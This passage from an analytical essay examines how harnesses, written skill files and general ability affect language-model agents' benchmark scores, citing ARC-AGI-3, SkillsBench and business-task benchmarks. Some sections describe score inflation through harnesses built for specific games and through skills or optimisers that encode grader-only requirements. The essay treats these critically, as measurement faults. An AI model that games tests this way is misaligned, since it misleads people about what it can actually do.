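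OpenAI doesn't give a score for each setting alone. Astra's results suggest that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61 points. Compaction may account for much of that gain.

The better harness did not make the two models equal:

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
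|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The rows use different games, but this probably favours Sol, which scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness. Even so, Sol with the better settings scored 24 points less than Astra without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

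Other harnesses give the model much more help. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Some harnesses contain solutions to particular games. Noqta reports that ARC Prize tested a harness engineered for specific public games, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on one game and 0% on another. The high score is mostly evidence of what the engineers knew about that game. François Chollet of ARC Prize therefore rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

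### The office exam

In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 practical Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from China's national computer exam. A program checked 7,118 details of the finished documents, such as whether a heading had the right font. The best system limited to a single turn scored 36.6%, and the best coding agent scored 68.8%.

Those two scores come from different models. The 36.6% belongs to Claude Opus 4.7 and the 68.8% to GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. The proper comparison is within each model:

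| Model | Setting | Score | Programs that ran | Score divided by share that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Single turn | 36.2% | 56.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 68.8% | 99.0% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single turn | 36.6% | 61.5% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 53.0% | 98.0% | 54% |

In the single-turn setting, the model wrote one Python program with a fixed set of libraries and got no feedback on whether it worked. The agents had up to an hour per task and unlimited turns. Codex averaged 50 turns and Claude Code 23. The agents could also control Microsoft Office directly, including features that the Python libraries lack. But the single-turn models received prepared instructions and screenshots, while the agents got only the raw exam paper and files.

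The last column suggests that most of the gain came from repairing programs that crashed. When programs ran, the agents' documents were only slightly better than the single-turn ones for GPT-5.5, and slightly worse for Opus. This calculation is rough, because single-turn programs may have crashed on harder tasks. Direct control of Office probably mattered too, especially in PowerPoint, where GPT-5.5 gained 44 points. Lv and colleagues warn against crediting the improvement to feedback alone, since time, tools and harness also changed.

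The two models scored almost the same in a single turn but 16 points apart as agents. GPT-5.5 may be better at using feedback, or Codex may be a better harness for this work. Running each model in the other's harness would help separate these explanations.

Once the crashes were gone, most of the remaining errors involved details such as the name of a built-in style or the internal code for an animation. A person picks these from a menu, but an agent has to know them or look them up. Lv and colleagues suggest storing these details in reusable procedures.

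### A procedure in a file

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define such a procedure as having four parts:

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R).$$

They call it an "agentic skill", but it is a stored procedure and not a capacity, so "written skill" is clearer. Let $O$ be the possible observations, $G$ the goals, $H$ the histories of a run, $A$ the actions and $\Sigma$ the library of other skills. A skill for the refund shop could then look like this:

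| Part | Form | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability condition $C$ | $O \times G \to \{0,1\}$ | Use it when a customer wants to cancel part of an order, but not to return something already delivered |
| Policy $\pi$ | $O \times H \to A \cup \Sigma$ | Look up the order, match the customer's description to an item code, read the cancellation policy, and cancel the item if it hasn't shipped and the policy allows it. After a timeout, check the order before trying again |
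| Termination condition $T$ | $O \times H \times G \to \{0,1\}$ | Stop when the order shows the cancellation and the refund, or when the customer knows why the shop can't cancel |
| Callable interface $R$ | Name, parameters, returns | `cancel_part_of_order(order_id, description)`, which returns the refund or a reason for refusing |

A tool such as `cancel_item` performs one operation on the item code it receives, but doesn't include a procedure for finding the right code. A plan can cover the whole job, but an agent makes it for one customer and normally discards it afterwards. A stored memory, such as a note that order 4417 contained a lamp and a kettle, records facts but not the steps for acting on them.

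The closest earlier concept is the option, from 1990s reinforcement learning. An option $(I, \pi, \beta)$ consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy and a stopping condition, which correspond to $C$, $\pi$ and $T$. Jiang and colleagues add the interface $R$ so that an agent or another program can call the skill by name, whereas in the options framework a higher-level policy chooses the option implicitly.

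Written skills in use today are looser than this. Most are folders containing a file called `SKILL.md`, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition closer to these folders, with three parts: a main instruction document, supporting resources and conditions for use. The instructions can include a rule for stopping, and there is no separate callable interface.

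In this format, the harness at first puts only each skill's name and description into the context. The model has to decide whether to open the file and, if it does, follow the instructions. So the usefulness of a written skill usually depends on the model's agentic skill, and the same file can help one model much more than another.

### Do written skills help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science. Each task runs in its own container, and fixed tests determine whether the agent passes. Agents attempted each task without skills and with skills written by people. In three configurations, agents also wrote their own skills before starting the task. The human-written skills had to provide expertise for a class of problems without giving the answer to the test task, and the instructions never named the skill to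 use.

An early version of the results, which Jiang and colleagues cite, gave an average gain of 16.2 points from curated skills (those written by people) and a loss of 1.3 points from self-written ones. The current version covers 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task and condition. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Three of the models ran in two harnesses:

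| Model and harness | Without skills | With curated skills | Change from curated skills | Change from self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 | −11.5 |
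| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 | not tested |

Without written skills, changing the harness changed scores by less than 5 points. With them, Opus and Gemini each scored about 8 points higher in their own developers' harnesses. A harness may therefore matter partly because of how well it gets a model to use written skills.

The losses from self-written skills in the later version look much worse than −1.3, but they describe three particular configurations, while −1.3 is an average. The losses also don't come only from bad instructions. When Li and colleagues examined the runs, they found that some agents never discovered the skills they had written, and that writing them took effort away from the task. Other skills gave wrong instructions in confident terms. An agent that writes a skill before its first attempt has no results to learn from.

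Curated skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7 points), although agents had similar pass rates in both fields without them. Li and colleagues suggest that the gains are largest where the pretraining text contains little of the procedure needed. If so, the skills supply knowledge that the model lacks.

The layout of a skill also affects how agents use it. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two layouts of the same knowledge: one long file, and a short file with links to supporting documents. With the links, agents opened 3.85 skill resources per run instead of 1.18, but passed only 17 more of 410 attempts, a difference small enough to be chance.

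### What an audit found

Zhang and Long's November 2026 audit, *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, compared the instructions, skills and graders in SkillsBench. In three tasks, the grader enforced a requirement or definition that appeared in the skill but not in the task's instructions. One task involves a distance between places on a map, and the grader accepts an error of at most 10 metres. The answer depends on the map projection, which only the skill names. The ordinary distance over the Earth's surface is 3,553 km, but the grader's reference answer is 3,878 km, so an agent without the skill could calculate the ordinary distance correctly and still fail.

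Skills raised the average score on those three tasks by 74.6 points. Removing the tasks reduces the average gain in the audit's data from 18.7 to 16.1 points, so these faults explain only a small part of the benefit. The skills for those tasks also contain useful guidance, so the missing requirements may not account for all of the 74.6 points. But the audit wasn't exhaustive, and Zhang and Long name two more tasks with very large gains that need checking.

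Zhang and Long also examined whether curated skills make some tasks harder, as the benchmark's results had seemed to show. Of the 83 tasks they could analyse, 26 had a statistically significant gain and none had a significant loss. The audit didn't cover self-written skills, so this doesn't contradict the results for those. It also doesn't show that curated skills never do harm, because with three attempts per condition, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a task's success rate only if the drop was about 24 points or more. When Zhang and Long selected the cases with apparent losses and checked them on attempts they had set aside, an average loss of 9.9 points remained, so some of the harm may be real.

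The small number of attempts can also make it look useful to withhold skills from agents that already do well. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without a skill. It has a 34% chance of passing all three attempts without the skill. If a rule then withholds the skill and is scored on those same attempts, the measured pass rate is 100%, although the agent's real rate is still 70%. Zhang and Long found that such rules seemed to add 2 to 3 points when scored on the same attempts used to decide whether to withhold the skill, but gave no significant improvement on attempts that had been set aside.

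In the OpenHands harness, most of the inspected runs with curated skills also listed 48 built-in skills. The same list appeared in four of the six inspected runs that were supposed to have no skills, so some baseline runs also had written help.

### Skills that agents improve by testing

Agents can write much better skills when they can test them. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which one agent runs training tasks with a draft skill, reads the trajectories and rewrites the skill. Another agent reviews the changes. The first agent follows a written skill for improving skills, which it has revised by the same method.

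GPT-6 Luna, running in Codex, passed 45.5% of its attempts at 83 SkillsBench tasks without skills. It passed 42.9% with skills it had written beforehand, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with the optimised skills. The optimised skills also beat the human-written ones when Tao and colleagues changed the model (66.5% to 61.2%) or the harness (56.9% to 53.3%).

However, the comparison is uneven because the optimiser could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions, while the human authors wrote their skills independently of the benchmark. If an optimised skill includes a convention that only the grader requires, it will raise the score without making the agent better at the work. Zhang and Long found this problem in the human-written skills, and reading the tests makes it more likely.

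Most of the overall lead also comes from five mathematics tasks, where the optimised skills scored 92% and the human-written ones 40%. Without them, the lead falls from 4.3 points to little more than 1. Human-written skills did better in cybersecurity, science and finance. The experiment is good evidence that practice and feedback help agents write useful procedures, but it does little to show that agents now write them better than experts do.

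### Supplying an ability or revealing one

One view is that agentic skill belongs to the whole system. TNW argues that an assembled system scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Zhu and Cai's configured system reflects the same idea. This is the practical view for a shop owner, because the shop will use a particular model with a particular harness, and either can cause a refund to go wrong.

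The opposing view is that a good harness only reveals what the model can already do. OpenAI explains the low ARC-AGI-3 scores this way. It says its models retain their reasoning in training and in products, so a test that discards that reasoning puts them at a disadvantage. This fits Harding and Sharadin's point that failure under bad conditions doesn't show that a model lacks a capability.

The best evidence for the second view comes from ARC-AGI-3. The adapter contains no information about the games, so the rules that Astra discovered can't have come from it. The people who set the human baseline also kept their train of thought between moves. But deciding what to write down is part of keeping track of a task, and the Standard harness tests it. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes alone. By that standard, the adapter handles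 a part of the task that Astra does less well on its own.

The map task is a better example of a harness supplying missing information. A model may know how to use the required projection, but the task's instructions don't specify which one the grader expects. Similarly, even a very capable model can't know a particular shop's cancellation rules before reading them. The office exam falls in between, because the agents could repair their own mistakes but also had tools that the single-turn models lacked.

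An experiment in the refund shop could separate the two. Researchers would invent new cancellation rules that no model could have seen in training, and give several models the same requests and token budget under four conditions:

| Harness | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Plain loop with short notes | Nothing |
| Loop with reasoning retained | The model's own earlier thinking |
| Loop with a general reminder to check the order and the rules | A prompt to use what the model can already find |
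| Loop with a written skill for this shop | The rules and a procedure for applying them |

The rules would also be available through the `get_policy` tool in every condition, so a capable agent could succeed without the written skill. If retained reasoning or the general reminder raised success as much as the written skill did, the model already had the ability and the plain loop was keeping the model from using it. If only the written skill helped, the harness was supplying a procedure that the model couldn't work out for itself.

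The researchers would then change the rules in the shop's database but leave the written skill unchanged. An agent that noticed the conflict and followed the current policy would be showing skill of its own, while one that kept cancelling items under the old rules would be relying on the file. Running every model in every harness would also show whether a weak model with the written skill could match a strong one without it, and whether the models' ranking depended on the harness. SkillsBench comes closest to this design, but its three models shared only one harness, OpenHands.

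## Does agentic skill rise with general ability?

Models that answer more science and maths questions correctly also tend to do better as agents. If one measure of general ability predicted nearly all the differences between agents, there would be little reason to treat agentic skill as separate. A shop owner could then skip most agent testing and pick the model with the best general score.

It is easy to confuse the claims that fluency predicts agentic skill, that general ability predicts it, and that general ability is enough for it. Fluency did predict agentic skill across the history of language models, but it is of little use as a predictor now that nearly all of them write well. General ability can predict agentic skill without being enough for it.

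### One number for many tests

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of widely used benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79).

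Researchers summarise such patterns with components. A component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The first component has the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models, and the second captures as much as possible of what is left. If ten tests measured ten unrelated abilities, the first component would account for only about 10% of the variation. If every pair of $k$ tests had the same correlation $r$, its share would be

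$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k},$$

which is 76% for ten tests with a correlation of 0.73.

In two analyses of language models' benchmark scores, a single underlying dimension explained between about half and three quarters of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a closely related method, and the first component explained about half. It covered a larger set of benchmarks, but many scores were missing and had to be estimated.

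The answer also depends on which tests are included in the analysis. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study from 2023 found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. It argues that such an analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. If hardly any of the tests measure agentic skill, the analysis can't reveal it as a separate ability.

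*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to argue that a few underlying dimensions account for performance on many tasks. It also reported that simpler, non-agentic benchmarks precisely predicted the agent performance of models such as GPT-4.

Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and gives each model a single number. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on the same scale. If model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $\alpha_b$, the expected score is

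$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine how large a point is. Ten points at one end of the scale may not be the same increase in ability as ten points at the other.

### Old models and new ones

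Benchmarks agree partly because they are used to compare weak models with strong ones. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. But the shop owner is choosing between models released within a few months of each other, which different tests may rank differently.

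On Thinkingbox, the benchmark of business tasks, success at the retailer and success at the bank have a rank correlation of 0.79 across 14 models. Among the seven models with the highest overall scores, the correlation is only 0.14 (own arithmetic from Li and colleagues' results). Seven models is a very small sample, and selecting them by overall score itself lowers the correlation. Still, the leading models can rank quite differently on two similar jobs.

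Epoch's second component also relates to agentic skill. It gives positive weights to tests such as OSWorld and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard maths. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored highest on it, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title, and GPT-5 scored lowest. The component is barely larger than one that random data would produce, so it is weak evidence that agentic skill is separate from general ability.

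Epoch's post offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every test. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. The post slightly favours the contingent explanation, partly because developers spend so much on training environments for particular industries.

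### Predicting agents from ordinary tests

The ECI can't show whether general ability predicts agentic skill, because agentic tests are among its inputs. A fairer method is to predict agents' scores from tests where the model only answers questions or writes code. Two recent studies used this method and got quite different results.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) started with about 60,000 items from 19 non-agentic benchmarks, including tests of single tool calls. For each agentic benchmark, they selected the 100 items whose results best tracked agents' scores, and used them to predict the score of a model left out of the selection. Across 14 models, the predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and ranked 84% of model pairs correctly.

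*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each of 15 models seven fixed scores, including ones for knowledge, reasoning and following format instructions. It used these scores to predict success on τ²-bench's banking tasks.

| Study | Agentic test | Rank correlation of predicted and actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | GAIA (web research) | 0.79 |
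| Song and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 0.67 |
| Song and colleagues | SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 0.89 |
| Song and colleagues | SWT-Bench (writing tests) | 0.89 |
| Guo and colleagues | τ²-bench banking | 0.42 |

The results differ partly because Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, while Guo and colleagues left out whole families. In Song's study, 11 of the 14 models had a close relative among the rest, so Claude Opus 4.5, for example, could help predict Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out whole families is a harder test and closer to predicting a model from a new developer. Guo and colleagues also fitted seven weights to no more than 14 models, and each model made only about 97 attempts, so luck alone could add around 5 points of error to each score.

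One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also has a large effect on Guo and colleagues' results. A plain average of the seven scores has a rank correlation of 0.50 with their overall measure of how well each model carried out its tasks. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation rises to 0.67 (own arithmetic).

*PACE*'s results are less solid than the average suggests. When Song and colleagues stopped resampling the agentic scores during fitting, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39. Oddly, 65 of the 100 items selected for SWE-bench Verified test visual understanding, although the benchmark involves only text and code. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the leading models best, whereas most of the models can already do the coding items. This fits the idea of a general factor, since scores on visual items apparently help to predict coding performance. It also means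 that the items don't necessarily test the skills the agent uses.

*APTBench* (2025) found that base models' scores on three general benchmarks were poor predictors of their agent scores after they were trained to follow instructions. The general scores were close together, which would weaken any correlation. The later training differs between developers and could also have changed how the models ranked.

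### A higher index, a lower score

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.4 by about 11 points on the ECI, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But on Thinkingbox, Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts, compared with 65.36% for GPT-5.4.

| Company | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 76.33% | 71.73% | 4.60 |
| Car insurer | 62.65% | 46.55% | 16.10 |
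| Hotel chain | 68.12% | 55.87% | 12.25 |
| Bank | 65.34% | 60.87% | 4.47 |
| Consultancy | 54.60% | 56.83% | −2.23 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. If the two models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's overall lead is about 2 to 12 points. But roughly four fifths of the lead comes from the insurer and the hotel chain, so it may reflect how the models handle those two sets of rules more than how well they act in general.

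The settings could have lowered Astra's score on Thinkingbox. Li and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort where they could set it, and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised Astra's score a lot in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness. GPT-5.4 had the same restrictions, but they may have lowered its score less.

The harness may also have suited one model better than the other, even though both had the same prompts and tools. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a shared setup makes it easier to attribute differences to the models, but it doesn't guarantee an equal fit. The simulated customer was GPT-5.4-mini, from the same family as one of the two models tested, and Li and colleagues can't rule out that this affected the conversations. The results also don't show whether either model had trained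 on similar work.

The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Astra passed all 20 attempts on more tasks than GPT-5.4 did, but it also failed all 20 on more tasks. Failing every attempt suggests a stable cause, such as misreading a policy the same way each time. Rerunning the tasks Astra always failed, with more reasoning and a different simulated customer, would help identify the cause.

### A small model beats a large one

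In the other striking case, Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 51.70%, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, scored 4.66%. The 47-point gap is too large to plausibly be sampling error. But a larger model isn't necessarily more capable in general. Mistral Large 3 uses only 41 billion of its parameters for each token, and it came out in December 2025, about eight months before Qwen3.8-27B. The case is good evidence against choosing an agent by its parameter count, but it only weakly supports the idea that general ability and agentic skill diverge.

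The comparison was also uneven because Mistral Large 3 ran with reasoning switched off, while Qwen3.8-27B could reason before acting. Mistral Large 3 does have some customer service ability, since it passed most of τ-bench's retail tests. Qwen3.8-27B scored 51.70% before Li and colleagues trained it, so their training can't explain its lead.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows why no single reversal should be given too much weight. It scored 32.09% on Thinkingbox, far below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 59.19%. When Li and colleagues gave it 164 short programming problems five times each, it wrote identical programs all five times on 122 of them, while OpenAI's models did so on at most 16. Li and colleagues couldn't verify the settings used for the Claude runs on those problems, and a configuration fault could also have affected Thinkingbox's business tasks.

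Scores on those programming problems, from a benchmark called HumanEval+, were poor predictors of scores on Thinkingbox. Across eight models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.50, or 0.71 without Opus 4.6. All eight models scored between 90.73% and 95.24% on HumanEval+, so small differences determined their order. o3-pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+ but 46 points behind on Thinkingbox.

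A broader measure predicts agentic skill better on the few models available. Five models appear in both Guo and colleagues' study and Thinkingbox: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6. The average of each model's seven non-agentic scores has a rank correlation of 0.90 with its success on Thinkingbox (own arithmetic). The two rankings differ only in the order of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. With five models, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result supports the claim that general ability predicts agentic skill but doesn't show precisely how well.

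### Is general ability enough?

Even if general ability predicts agentic skill well across models, it can be wrong about a particular model. Suppose the two scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Among models with the same general ability, the standard deviation of agentic scores is then $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation across all models. A share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$ of model pairs rank in the same order on both scores.

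| Correlation | Remaining spread | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 91% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 59% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 86% |

High general ability does not guarantee that a model can do the job, even when it has the tools and the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best counterexample. It had the third-highest average of 15 models on Guo and colleagues' seven tests, but its overall score for carrying out the banking tasks was second to last, almost 14 points below the prediction. All three Claude models beat their predictions by 5 to 8 points. The ranking of these gaps was similar when Guo and colleagues split the tasks into separate groups, so the gaps aren't just the result of a few unlucky tasks.

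In a further experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 continued the same conversations from the same point, with identical databases and tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rules most often, and Fable 5 did so only occasionally. A general instruction to check the requirements before acting didn't change that order. Because the models started from the same point, bad luck earlier in the conversation can't explain the difference. However, the starting points included cases the researchers had already inspected, AI models did the scoring, and all the conversations came from one banking simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro might also do much better in a harness built by its developer.

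Training on business tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's Thinkingbox score by about 9 points. Such narrow training probably didn't make the model much better at science or maths, but researchers would need to check this by giving it the same general tests before and after training. If only the agentic score rose, something besides general ability must have been limiting the model before training.

None of this shows that a very able model must be a poor agent, or that one that does poorly would still do so with better settings and clear written rules. General scores are most useful for making a shortlist of models. Song and colleagues propose their 100 questions as a cheap screen before a full agent test. The shop would still have to try the shortlisted models with its own orders and cancellation policy.
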